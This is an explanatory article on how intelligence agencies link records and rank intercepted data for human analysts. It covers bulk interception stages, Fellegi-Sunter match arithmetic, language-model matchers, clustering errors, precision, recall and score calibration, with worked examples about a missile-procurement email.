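# Machine ranking and linking of intelligence data for human analysts

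## What does a ranking and linking system do, and what is left to the analyst?

Machine ranking and linking software sorts the data an intelligence agency has gathered so that analysts can start with the items most likely to matter. Agencies use it because they collect far more than their staff can read. The software links records that seem to concern the same person, object or event, scores each item by likely relevance, and lists the highest scores first. An analyst then reads down from the top and works out what the material means. Whether analysts rely on the ranking too much, too little or about right is a separate question that is harder to answer.

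An intelligence analyst answers questions for people who have to act on the answers, such as ministers, military commanders and police. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a plain-language guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, compares the job to a detective's: gathering evidence, looking at patterns of behaviour, finding links between clues, and sometimes getting it wrong. The guide also distinguishes puzzles, which can be solved by finding the right evidence, from mysteries, where the analyst can only predict. Where an enemy will attack is a puzzle, because tanks and radio transmissions can reveal the answer. An example of a mystery is a country's foreign policy in ten years, which no existing document can settle. A ranked list helps most directly with puzzles, because the evidence that answers them may be in the data being ranked.

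"Multi-source" analysis combines several kinds of material. Intercepts are communications or signals captured in transit. Agent reports come from people who secretly pass on information, and imagery comes from satellites, drones and aircraft. Travel and financial records show who flew where and who paid whom. Open sources are those anyone can consult, such as newspapers, company registers and social media. Each kind leaves gaps that another may fill. A satellite photograph can show a new building without showing its purpose, and a bank transfer record gives the amount and the two account holders but seldom the reason for the payment.

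Dstl estimates that reading everything available would take millions of analysts. The material also varies in form, speed of arrival and truthfulness. William Adkins, deputy head of the agency that runs US spy satellites, told a summit in August 2026 that his staff were looking for "more needles in bigger haystacks" and that there were too few people to go through the data, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

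### One email, from collection to action

The fullest public description of how an agency narrows down such a mass of data comes from a 2016 official review by the lawyer David Anderson. It describes how GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, carries out bulk interception, the large-scale capture of communications in transit. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) summarises his account as three stages: collection, filtering and selection for examination. GCHQ commissioned that study from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank.

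Suppose an analyst is trying to find out how a foreign state buys equipment for its missile programme, and a shipping agent somewhere sends an email confirming the delivery date of a vacuum furnace.

GCHQ first chooses which bearers to tap, based on the likely intelligence value of the traffic they carry. A bearer is a single communications link, such as one channel inside an undersea cable. If the email travels over a link GCHQ has not tapped, no later stage can recover it. Automated systems then filter the collected traffic, keeping communications that may have intelligence value and discarding those least likely to. In the third stage, GCHQ runs queries on what remains. A simple query looks for an individual target, for instance by a known telephone number. A complex query combines several criteria, perhaps the furnace's trade name, a country and a freight term. GCHQ does not know of the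 shipping agent, so only a complex query will bring up this email.

The queries may still return more than anyone can read, even about known targets. Analysts then triage the results, deciding which to examine first, later or never. With 3,000 results and one afternoon, for example, an analyst might open only the 60 that carry an invoice. In Anderson's account, analysts did this by "experience and judgement". The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the UK agencies' use of surveillance powers. In its annual report for 2018, quoted by Babuta and colleagues, IPCO was confident that analysts do not review most of the data that bulk collection brings in.

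Linking and ranking software takes over part of that triage. Its first task is record linkage, which means deciding whether records in different sources refer to the same person, object or event. The telephone number in the email's signature also appears on a customs declaration, and a man with almost the same name as the shipping agent flew to the port of delivery a week earlier. The software proposes that all three records concern one man, though it may be wrong about the passenger.

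The system then ranks the items. In GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, a researcher at the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, explains one way of doing this. A trained person reads a subset of the documents and marks which are important, and a model learns from those examples and then goes through a much larger collection far faster than a person could. Each item gets a score, say 0.83 for the email on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system ranks the items by score. The agency also sets a threshold, the score above which an item reaches an analyst. If the threshold is 0.7, the analyst's list includes the email but not a message that scored 0.69. A team that can read 200 items a day has a reason to set the threshold so that about 200 pass, whatever the items below it contain.

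Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a critical article from July 2026, points out that a language model matches on meaning, so it can bring up a person whose messages never contain the word the analyst had in mind. This helps the missile analyst, since a careful buyer will not write "furnace". The article treats it as a danger to privacy, because US rules on searching for Americans' messages apply when somebody types in a name or an address, and a language model can find those messages without either.

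The human examination begins when the analyst opens the email. The analyst reads the original text, compares the customs declaration with the passenger record, and considers innocent explanations, since makers of surgical implants also buy vacuum furnaces. If the email still looks suspicious, the analyst weighs it with other evidence, perhaps an agent's report about the buyer and a satellite image of a new workshop, and writes an assessment of what is going on and how confident the reader should be in that judgement.

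For that last step, two directives for the US intelligence agencies, ICD 203 and ICD 206, require analysts to document where each claim in a finished report comes from, describe the quality and credibility of the sources, and distinguish what they know from what they infer. Just Security explains that a reader must be able to retrieve the sources and check them. A score provides none of this information. A score of 0.83 gives an analyst a reason to open an email, but it isn't evidence of what the furnace is for.

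Somebody other than the analyst usually takes action. Officials may refuse an export licence, customs officers may hold the cargo, or the agency may start collecting on the shipping agent directly. In a war, a similar list can inform the choice of strike targets.

The machine stops after ranking the email at 0.83, and a person does everything from examination onwards. No person looked at the message at 0.69, and nothing more happened to it after the automated sorting. So "a human makes the assessment" is true of such a system only for items above the threshold.

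### Augmented intelligence and the ways reliance goes wrong

Babuta and colleagues use the term augmented intelligence for systems that support human analysis. They include three kinds of work: automated hearing, reading and seeing, such as transcribing or translating intercepted calls; filtering, flagging and triage; and behavioural analytics, which covers forecasts of what individual people will do. This category is broad, and forecasts about individuals fit awkwardly in it. A narrower sense suits ranking and linking, in which augmented intelligence is software that gathers, links and flags information for a person to assess, and does not make the assessment itself. A system fits this definition if it shows an analyst the shipping agent's email, customs form and flight record, but not if it labels him an arms smuggler and adds him to a watchlist.

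The three researchers concluded that none of the uses of AI identified in the study could replace human judgement. They had unusually good access, and their evidence came mainly from confidential interviews and focus groups across the UK national security community. But the evidence is old. They wrote in April 2020, and their example of rapid progress in handling language was GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced the year before. Their conclusion reflects what officials and experts then thought software could do, and it needs checking against what agencies have done since.

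Leaving the assessment to a person helps only if that person relies on the machine's output as much as its accuracy warrants. Automation bias is relying on it too much, as when an analyst accepts every link the software proposes without opening the records, although one in five has turned out wrong. Algorithm aversion is relying on it too little, as when an analyst ignores the ranked list after one embarrassing false match and goes back to keyword searches that find less.

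A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output, such as reporting that the shipping agent flew to the port when the passenger was his cousin. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when nobody opened the message scored 0.69, which named the buyer.

A single error of either kind is poor evidence of bias. If nineteen in twenty proposed links are correct, an analyst who accepts them for routine work will occasionally be wrong but may still be relying on them sensibly. Outsiders can't identify automation bias without knowing how accurate the output was and how much weight the analyst gave it, and they seldom know either. Just Security warns that analysts may trust leads from language models too much, since these sound confident and reasoned even when the evidence is weak. This prediction is plausible, but only tests on analysts could confirm it.

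### Items, links and people

It matters what the score is attached to. A score on an item, such as the email, is an estimate that the item is relevant to the analyst's question. The analyst can check the score in a minute or two by reading the item, and a wrong score wastes that time.

A link's score estimates how likely it is that two records belong together. Checking a link takes longer than checking a ranking, because the analyst has to go back to both sources and may find nothing in either that settles the point. A mistake also does more harm. If the system links the shipping agent to the wrong passenger, that passenger's flights, payments and contacts all appear to be the agent's, and the same error affects every later item about either man.

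A score on a person is a different kind of claim, usually about what that person will do, and there may be nothing to check it against. Just Security notes that if a system flags somebody as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the flag was false or something prevented the attack. Babuta and colleagues draw a "crucial distinction" between flagging content for a human operator and trying to predict suspicious behaviour. They expect more from flagging, even when the analyst's task concerns a particular individual.

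A system that ranks only items can end up ranking people without anybody deciding that it should. An agency may display the items grouped by person, with the person who has the most high-scoring items at the top. The analyst then sees a ranked list of people, although nobody has built a model of how dangerous each person is. People about whom the agency already holds the most records will tend to rank higher on that list.

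### What is publicly known of use in 2026

On 8 September 2026, David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that the agency was looking at ways to use AI to triage much more of its material (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). NSA data includes intercepted foreign communications and the signals that radars and weapons emit. Imbordino expected work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster".

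A month earlier, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said that the NSA had used AI for decades and aimed to enhance its analysts, not replace them. According to GovCIO Media, he also said that people give the final approval on whether AI systems comply with the law. This approval is a safeguard on the system as a whole and does not mean that a person has looked at what any given ranking left out. Such remarks are also weak evidence about daily practice because they come from senior officials describing their plans in public.

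The CIA has announced plans that go further. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The tools would triage material and flag trends for people to review, which is augmented intelligence in the narrow sense. But they would also help to draft key judgments, the sentences in which an intelligence report states its conclusions. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking. Still, editing a machine's draft conclusion is a different job from reading a ranked pile and writing the conclusion from scratch, and over-reliance on the draft could affect the assessment itself.

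Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved in writing it, and adds that the coworkers are due in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or says whether anybody checked it before it went to readers. If Semafor's description is right, the report is not an example of augmented intelligence, because the software went beyond ranking and wrote the report itself. It was one report among more than 300 AI projects at the agency the previous year, so it shows what the CIA is willing to do with AI rather than how most of its analysts work.

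Much less is public about the UK. Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes much state surveillance, published the results of its own inquiry on 3 November 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* says that intelligence agencies use such tools "almost entirely in secret" and that the tools can probably map relationships between people and identify targets. The group worked from leaked documents, procurement notices and official statements, and its full report on the UK agencies adds that it also relied on assumptions drawn from other countries' uses and from what AI tools can do. The inquiry is a reasonable guide to what GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 could be doing with ranked and linked data, but it is thin evidence of what they actually do, as the group more or less concedes.

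IPCO, which oversees the UK's use of investigatory powers, expects AI to have an early and significant impact on the gathering, collation, analysis and assessment of information, according to UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers*. IPCO (2025) said that it would raise the use of AI during inspections, and that it chiefly wanted to understand whether AI increases the number of people whom the authorities can investigate and how it changes the intrusion on privacy. An agency that sorts faster can also open more cases, an effect that is easy to overlook because officials present triage software as a way to get through the existing backlog.

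Little is known about how analysts respond to these systems, partly because of secrecy and partly because their responses are hard to study. Dstl's researchers could watch intelligence experts work with old systems and new AI, but they found controlled experiments less helpful than they had hoped. Too few people were available for the results to reach statistical significance. In real operations, nobody could say what would have happened if the analyst had decided differently.

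## How does the machine link records from different sources?

Linking the shipping agent's email to a customs declaration and a flight record requires inference, and statisticians have worked on this problem, called record linkage, since the 1940s. Intelligence agencies publish very little about how they do it, so the evidence comes from people who link voter rolls, court files, medical records and sanctions lists. The same arithmetic should apply to intelligence work, but the error rates may differ because intelligence targets are more likely than voters to be trying to avoid recognition.

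### Preparing the records and choosing pairs

Sources can record the same person's name differently. A passenger record might use "NOVAK/PETR MR", a customs form might have "Petr" and "Novák" in separate boxes, and an email signature might have only "P. Novak". The software first splits every record into common fields, such as surname, birth date, city and phone number, and converts each field to a standard format. It removes accents, expands abbreviations and determines whether 03/04/1971 is in March or April.

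Cleaning up a record doesn't always settle whom it describes. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) gives an example from a list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war. One entry is for Julian Andres Ramos Rojas, and another, garbled by scanning software, is for "Jiliam Rmaos", who died on the same day in the same municipality. The two entries may describe one man, or a father and son.

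A million records make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare in detail. The software therefore compares only records that share some feature, such as a birth year, which is called blocking. The geneticist Howard Newcombe and his colleagues used blocking in 1959 when they built the first automatic linkage system to connect births in British Columbia with the parents' marriages. They compared two records only if the surnames had the same Soundex code, which roughly represents how a name sounds. Ayad and Ayot, for instance, both become A300. According to Binette and Steorts, the system found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

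Blocking rules out all the other pairs without comparing them. If a clerk types 1917 for 1971 and the software blocks on birth year, it never compares the two records. Drawing on their work at the retailer Walmart, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Entity Resolution in Practice* that lowering a threshold later can't bring the pair back. On a test set of music recordings, a single search index missed 67 true pairs, and adding more indexes of the same type recovered only 11 of them. An agency would struggle to notice such a loss because a pair lost at blocking has no score, unlike the unread message in the missile case, which had a score of 0.69.

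### Scoring a pair

The simplest rule is to link two records only if every field agrees, but a single typing error can make it miss a match. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method that weighs each field by how strongly agreement on it suggests that the records belong to the same person. For each field, it uses m, the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person, and u, the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Two strangers have about a 50% chance of being the same sex but a tiny chance of having the same birth date, so a shared birth date is much stronger evidence of a match than being the same sex.

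The weight of an agreement is log2(m/u), and the weight of a disagreement is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Adding the weights is the same as multiplying the underlying ratios. Suppose the software compares the shipping agent's customs file with the passenger record. The surname, birth date and city agree, but the phone numbers differ.

| Field | m | u | Multiplies the odds by | Weight |
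|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 6.6 |
| Birth date agrees | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 13.1 |
| City agrees | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Phone disagrees | 0.6 | close to 0 | about 0.4 | −1.3 |
| All four fields | | | about 4.8 million | 22.2 |

The factor of 4.8 million must be multiplied by the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before anyone looked at the fields. If the travel data cover 10 million people and one of them is the agent, the prior odds that a given passenger is the agent are about 1 to 10 million. Multiplying by 4.8 million gives odds of 0.48 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus themselves gives a probability of 0.48/1.48, or about 32%, so even with so large a factor, the passenger is probably somebody else.

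The result makes more sense if one counts people. Among 10 million strangers, the number who share the agent's surname, birth date and city by chance is on average 10 million × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.05, or 0.5. The agent's own record would show this exact pattern only about 24% of the time, since records contain errors and people move house and change phones. The odds are therefore about two to one that the match is a coincidence. Large databases produce convincing coincidences. The FBI, for example, tied the Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid train bombings by a fingerprint that was not his.

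The same four fields would be strong evidence in a smaller search. If the analyst had reason to think the agent was one of 10,000 people who flew to the port that month, the odds would be about 479 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.8%. An analyst who sees only which fields matched can't tell these two situations apart.

Fellegi and Sunter's method has two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person reviews those in between. They proved that, for given limits on false links and on missed links, no other rule sends fewer pairs to a person. The passenger at 32% is an obvious candidate for review. A system with a single threshold would either add his flights to the agent's file or drop them, and the analyst might never learn that the match was in doubt.

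Software can estimate m and u without examples of known matches. It starts with rough guesses, calculates how likely each pair is to match, uses the results to recalculate m and u, and repeats this until the values barely change. The UK's Ministry of Justice (2026) links people's records across its separate systems every week, and re-estimates the model only when it needs updating. Estimates based on ordinary people may be wrong for someone who is hiding. If the agent changes his phone every month, a different number is almost no evidence that the passenger is someone else. The factor for the phone then rises from 0.4 to nearly 1, and the probability of a match rises from 32% to about 54%.

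Multiplying the factors is valid only if the fields are independent, both among true matches and among pairs of records from different people. In each group, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely. Real fields often aren't independent. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* notes that a postcode almost determines the city, so a model that uses both counts much of the same evidence twice. Resnick's *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* points out that two different people who share a first name are more likely to share a surname, because names vary by ethnicity.

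The effect can be large. Suppose the agent comes from a town where two strangers have a one in ten chance of sharing a surname, instead of one in a hundred. If the records already match on city, a matching surname multiplies the odds by 9.5 rather than 95, and the probability that he was the passenger falls from 32% to under 5%. Software that assumes independence would still report 32%. Binette and Steorts cite work from 2019 suggesting that the assumption reduces accuracy only slightly when the fields distinguish people well, and more when they don't. The assumption is least safe when records contain little more than a common name and a town, as may be the case with intercepted messages.

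### Language models as matchers

Older linkage tools compare names letter by letter. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that one common measure gives Robert and Roberta a similarity of 0.97, but Robert and the nickname Bob only 0.50. A name in Cyrillic shares no letters with the same name in English. Language models have an advantage in matching these variants because their training text often refers to one person in several ways.

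Dasanaike's tool EnsembleLink uses small language models that run on the user's own machine. For each record, it retrieves up to 60 candidates, half by similarity of meaning and half by shared runs of letters. Several scoring methods then rate each candidate, and the methods that usually agree with the others get more weight. Dasanaike compared EnsembleLink with Splink and fastLink, which both use the Fellegi-Sunter method, and with fuzzylink, which has OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label some pairs and learns from those labels.

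In one test, the tools searched a file of a million North Carolina records for voters who had moved house, using only name and birth year. In another, they matched names of people, organisations and places in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, to their English forms. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) with recall (the share of true links that the tool finds). Dasanaike also removed the true match for one in five records and counted how often each tool still linked those records to something.

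| Result (%) | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters: F1 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Voters with no true match: linked anyway | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Names across languages: F1 | 75.9 | 66.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Names with no true match: linked anyway | 33.6 | 28.9 | 88.4 | 88.2 |

On clean official records, a method from 1969 does as well as a language model. Across languages, the older tools are close to useless, and the new ones are much better but still make many mistakes. An agency will often search for people who are not in the other database, and in this test EnsembleLink wrongly matched a third of such names. Extra fields help a lot. EnsembleLink scored 70.1 on place names alone and 95.1 with the country and region added. The people and organisations in the test all appear in Wikidata, a public database that language models have probably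 seen in training, so a shipping agent nobody has written about may be harder to match.

The closest public data to an intelligence file come from sanctions lists and watchlists. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. Staff at OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges such lists, decided which pairs matched. The organisation's older rule-based software reached an F1 of 91.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 99.0%. A smaller DeepSeek model that an agency could run on its own computers reached 98.2%, but took about 70 seconds per pair.

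The types of error differed too. Of the rule-based software's decisions, 14.1% were false links and only 0.4% were missed links, because OpenSanctions had set a low threshold and left its staff to remove the false links. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.9% and 0.7%. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model from Anthropic, made fewer false links (0.6%) but more missed ones (6.1%). The models had instructions to look for conflicts between records, and they sometimes treated a one-day difference between dates as proof that the records described different people.

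The older, rule-based software could give a high match score to records of two different people. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons has two men called Khalid Mehmood, one in Lahore and one in Attock, with different fathers and different national identity numbers. The software scored their records 0.98 out of 1, though a person who opened both would see the conflict at once.

An intelligence system could get far more of its links wrong than an F1 of 99% in this test suggests. True matches made up 77% of the test pairs, so answering "same" every time would have scored 87%. A third of the pairs were automatic matches that nobody had judged separately. GPT-4o accepted roughly 4% of the pairs that were different. If only one candidate pair in a hundred were a true match, that error rate would produce about four false links for every correct one. The error rate in practice might be lower, since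 the false pairs in the test were hard ones that had already survived blocking. It might also be higher, because Smith and colleagues found many of the language models' mistakes in pairs that crossed from one script to another, and these made up less than 4% of the test.

Cost also limits how far a language model can replace the older steps. Pavani and colleagues paid about $450 per million pairs to have a leading model judge them. At that price, checking every pair among a million records would cost about $225 million, so blocking remains necessary. The team then had the model label a sample and trained a small matcher on its answers, which cut the cost to $12 per million pairs.

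### Grouping records into people

A score covers two records at a time, but an agency may hold dozens on one person. *Clustering and Solving the Right Problem*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains that the group links records of people killed and sometimes has three, four or more reports of the same death. After scoring the pairs, the software has to decide which records belong together. It usually does this by following the links between them. If A matches B and B matches C, it treats all three as records of one person, even if it never compared A with C.

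Pavani and colleagues describe how record linking can fail. Two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, have full records with different addresses and phone numbers. A third record has only the name. It matches the Portland record with a score of 0.91 and the Seattle record with a score of 0.88, because it has no address or phone number to conflict with theirs. The software follows both links and merges the two restaurants into one.

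The same could happen with records about people. Suppose the shipping agent, Petr Novak, has a cousin called Pavel, and a hotel register lists only "P. Novak". The software matches the entry to both men and so merges their records. If it holds 20 records on each, that one wrong link implies 400 matches between Petr's records and Pavel's, none of which the software had to score. The method in *TransClean* (2025) looks for inconsistencies among such implied matches, which can expose false links even when the correct matches aren't known.

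Following links can greatly improve the results or ruin them, depending on the data. In tests by Pavani and colleagues, it raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.89 on a set of academic references, where it joined scattered versions of the same paper. On five million voter records, it cut F1 from 0.67 to 0.002 because common values chained unrelated people into enormous groups. On place names, it lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.77 even though 99.4% of the links were correct to begin with, which contradicts their suggestion that the practice is safe when over 90% are correct.

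Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* that the risk of merging distinct people grows with the size of the population. They tested eleven ways of grouping records on three simulated datasets and on 6.9 million records from South Africa's HIV laboratory tests. The best methods look for dense clusters, in which most records match most of the others, and cut linkage error by up to 66% compared with grouping all records connected by links, directly or indirectly. A lone link between two dense clusters, which Splink's *Graph metrics* calls a bridge, often indicates a false match. Pavani and colleagues' software prevents false mergers more directly, by comparing up to three typical records from each group before merging them and stopping if it finds a clear conflict. On the place names, this raised F1 to 0.97. An agency could also ask an analyst to check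 the bridges, since these few links do the most damage if they are wrong.

Once the records are grouped, the software can draw a network with a point for each person or company and a line for each call, payment or shared flight. A contributor to about:intel from Palantir, which sells this type of software, argues that such pictures help analysts ask the right questions. That is plausible, but a line based on a 32% match looks as certain as any other unless the designers make it look different.

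Merging two people distorts a network more than splitting one person in two. Fegley and Torvik (2013), in *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, studied networks of biomedical authors and inventors. When they treated authors with the same surname and initials as one person, a measure of how often a person's co-authors also work with each other fell from 0.265 to 0.066. Splitting authors had relatively little effect. In an intelligence network, the merged Novak would look like a go-between for two circles of people who have never met, and an analyst may well be searching for a go-between. Splitting also does harm when the task is to find one man. If the software fails to link the buyer's two names, neither may look interesting.

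### Two reports from one origin

A system can link records correctly and still make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an agent tells British intelligence that a new workshop makes missile parts, and an allied service reports the same thing a week later. The software links both reports to the workshop, so the analyst sees two sources. But the allied report may come from the same agent, or from someone who heard it from him.

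Suppose the analyst initially gives the claim a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Two independent reports would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to 80%. If the second report merely repeats the first, the odds rise only fourfold and the probability should be 50%. This is the same independence problem that arises when comparing fields. To solve it, the software needs information about where each report came from, which it can't get by matching names and dates, and agencies often conceal their sources even from allies.

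Intelligence services have long graded reports by hand. The Admiralty system, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) say has been widely used since the 1940s, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and F means that nobody can judge the source. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), and 6 means that nobody can judge whether the information is true. A possibly true report from a usually reliable agent is a B3. If the allied report then seems to confirm it, the grade may rise to B1, which counts the same information twice.

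A ranking system needs numbers, and these grades convert badly. Treating the letters as a scale from one to six would rank an unknown source (F) below a known bad one (E). People also interpret the grades inconsistently. In 1975, Michael Samet had US Army captains judge the same grades in two different tasks, and in a third of cases the two answers conflicted or were ambiguous. In 2023, Mandel and colleagues asked small groups of intelligence analysts to rate the accuracy of information twice, and their ratings were less consistent when the letter and number pointed in opposite directions, as in A5.

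The letter and the number are also supposed to be separate judgements, but a 1968 study found that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Software that multiplied the two together would therefore count much of one opinion twice. To use a grade properly, an agency would have to check old reports against what turned out to be true and work out what share of true reports, and what share of false ones, had received that grade. Most sources reportedly get a B2. If the two shares are about equal for that grade, their ratio is close to 1, and a B2 should hardly change the odds that a report is true.

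## How does the machine decide what comes first?

The shipping agent's email scored 0.83 and reached an analyst, while a message that scored 0.69 did not. Scores like these may come from handwritten rules, from a model trained on items that analysts marked relevant, or from a language model that reads the items and puts them in order. Agencies publish almost nothing about which methods they use, so most of the evidence comes from research on web search, shopping and films.

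The software also needs something to score the items against. In search, the analyst supplies it by typing a query, such as the furnace's trade name and a country. In recommendation, the software selects items without a query, as a news app does. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), an article on recommendation in intelligence analysis, describes a project to give staff across the US intelligence agencies a daily report like the President's Daily Brief, but tailored to each person's work. The software for such a report has to find new items that the analyst may never have thought to search for.

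Recommendation could therefore find things that search would miss, but it works without a query, which gives at least a rough statement of what the analyst wants. The software has to guess instead, and according to the article, relevance has no universal measure because it depends on goals and circumstances that a computer can't observe directly. Commercial recommenders mostly rely on what people click, which causes other problems when those clicks also train the next ranking.

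### From hand-set points to trained models

The simplest scoring method is a points system. An analyst might give a message three points for the furnace's trade name, two for a freight term and minus four for a hospital's address. Anybody can read the rules and see why a message is near the top. But the points are guesses, and the rules catch only what the analyst thought to include. A standard formula called BM25 does something similar for any query. It gives an item credit for each query word the item contains, and more credit if the word is rare in the whole collection. BM25 would still miss an email that calls the furnace "the oven".

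Researchers began to estimate relevance statistically in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues, 2025). The software uses old messages that analysts have marked as relevant or not, and finds the weights for message features that best reproduce those marks. One common method, logistic regression, adds up the weights of a message's features to get a total, z, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

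Suppose the trained model starts at −2.0 and adds 2.0 for the trade name, 0.8 for the name of a certain port and 0.8 for an attached invoice. The shipping agent's email has all three features, so z is 1.6 and the score is 0.83. A message with the trade name and the port but no invoice has a z of 0.8 and scores 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, the missing invoice keeps that message from the analyst, even if it names the buyer.

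This is pointwise training, which treats each item separately. An analyst reading down a list cares more about whether the right items come first, so in the late 1990s researchers began training on pairs. The software takes one relevant and one irrelevant message and adjusts the weights if the irrelevant one scores higher. A basic version penalises a mistake at places 900 and 901 as heavily as one at places 1 and 2, although the analyst may never read that far. Listwise training deals with this by judging the whole list. One influential method still compares pairs, but weights each pair by how much swapping the two items would improve the list overall, so mistakes near the top count most.

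Neural networks later removed the need to choose features by hand. A network can process the query and message together and learn that "oven" sometimes means a furnace. Pandit and colleagues describe a method that trains a language model to output "true" or "false" for a query and a document, then uses the probability of "true" as the score. The results can be much better than those of a points system, but an analyst can no longer see which words put a message on the list.

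### A million messages, 200 of them relevant

The value of these methods depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are relevant. If an agency holds 1,000,000 messages and 200 of them are relevant to the missile programme, the base rate is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

Suppose 200 of a million messages are relevant, and a flag catches 90% of them but also wrongly picks out 1% of the others. The analyst receives 180 relevant messages and 9,998 irrelevant ones, so only 1.8% of the messages shown are relevant. The flag has high recall, the share of all relevant items that the analyst is shown, but low precision, the share of the items shown that are relevant.

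Now suppose that a ranking puts 120 relevant messages in its top 1,000, and the analyst reads those and stops.

| Method | Messages shown | Relevant ones among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 1,000 | 0.2 on average | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Flag | 10,178 | 180 | 1.8% | 90% |
| Top 1,000 of the ranking | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 60% |

The proportion of relevant messages is 600 times higher at the top of the ranking than in a random sample. A team that reads 200 messages a day would finish the top of the ranking in five days, but would need more than ten working weeks to read the flagged messages. By reading only the top, the team would miss 60 relevant messages that the flag would have caught. In all, 80 relevant messages fall below the cut-off, where probably nobody will read them. That may be acceptable if the team wants a general picture of the programme,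 but not if only one message gives the date of a test.

Even in the ranking's top 1,000 messages, 88% are irrelevant, though those 880 are only 0.09% of the 999,800 irrelevant messages. When relevant messages are this rare, a small change in the false alarm rate affects precision more than a large change in the share of relevant messages caught. If the flag caught all 200 relevant messages instead of 180, its precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

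Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is a useless measure here because software that flagged nothing would be 99.98% accurate, compared with 99% for the flag.

### Why 0.83 need not mean 83%

A ranking depends only on which scores are higher. If the software squared every score, the email's 0.83 would become 0.69 and no item would change places. According to *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022), the usual measures of a ranker depend only on the order, and almost none of the earlier research on training rankers addressed whether the scores were meaningful by themselves.

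A score is calibrated if it matches how often items with that score turn out to be relevant. For example, about 83 in 100 items scoring around 0.83 should be relevant. *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models* (2021) tested neural rankers on choosing the right reply in a conversation and found they were not reliably calibrated. Calibration also affects the order of results when an agency merges lists from different models. Without it, an email that one model scores 0.8 may be less likely to be relevant than a satellite image that another scores 0.6.

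Platt scaling is the usual way to turn relevance scores into probabilities. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of items whose relevance is known. *Explain then Rank* (2024) includes a version for language models. It asks the model 20 times whether an item is relevant, averages the answers and fits the curve to the averages.

But even a calibrated score can mislead if the base rate changes. Agencies have reason to train a model on a set with plenty of relevant examples, since a random sample of 5,000 messages might contain only one. Suppose half the training messages were relevant and the model was perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.83 then means odds of about 4.9 to 1. Among the million messages, the odds that any given message is relevant start at 1 to 4,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds for the email are 4.9 to 4,999, a probability of about 0.1%. The ranking stays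 the same, but an analyst who read "0.83" as "83% likely" would greatly overestimate the chance that the email is relevant.

### A good average with a bad corner

Overall recall can also hide a failure on rare kinds of item. Suppose 180 of the 200 relevant messages are emails and 20 are transcripts of phone calls in a dialect that the software handles badly. The top 1,000 contains 118 of the emails and two of the transcripts. Recall is 60% overall, about 66% for emails and 10% for calls. If the software missed every call, overall recall would fall by only one percentage point, so a manager watching that figure might not notice.

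*The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) corrects one of its own results on recommending toys. A trained ranker had seemed to do far better than a simple baseline, but the test group included 200 users from its training data. The ranker scored about 12 times as high as the baseline on those users, but lower than the baseline on 300 users it had never seen. Averaging the two groups had hidden the poor result. An agency could make the same mistake by testing a ranker on old cases used to train it.

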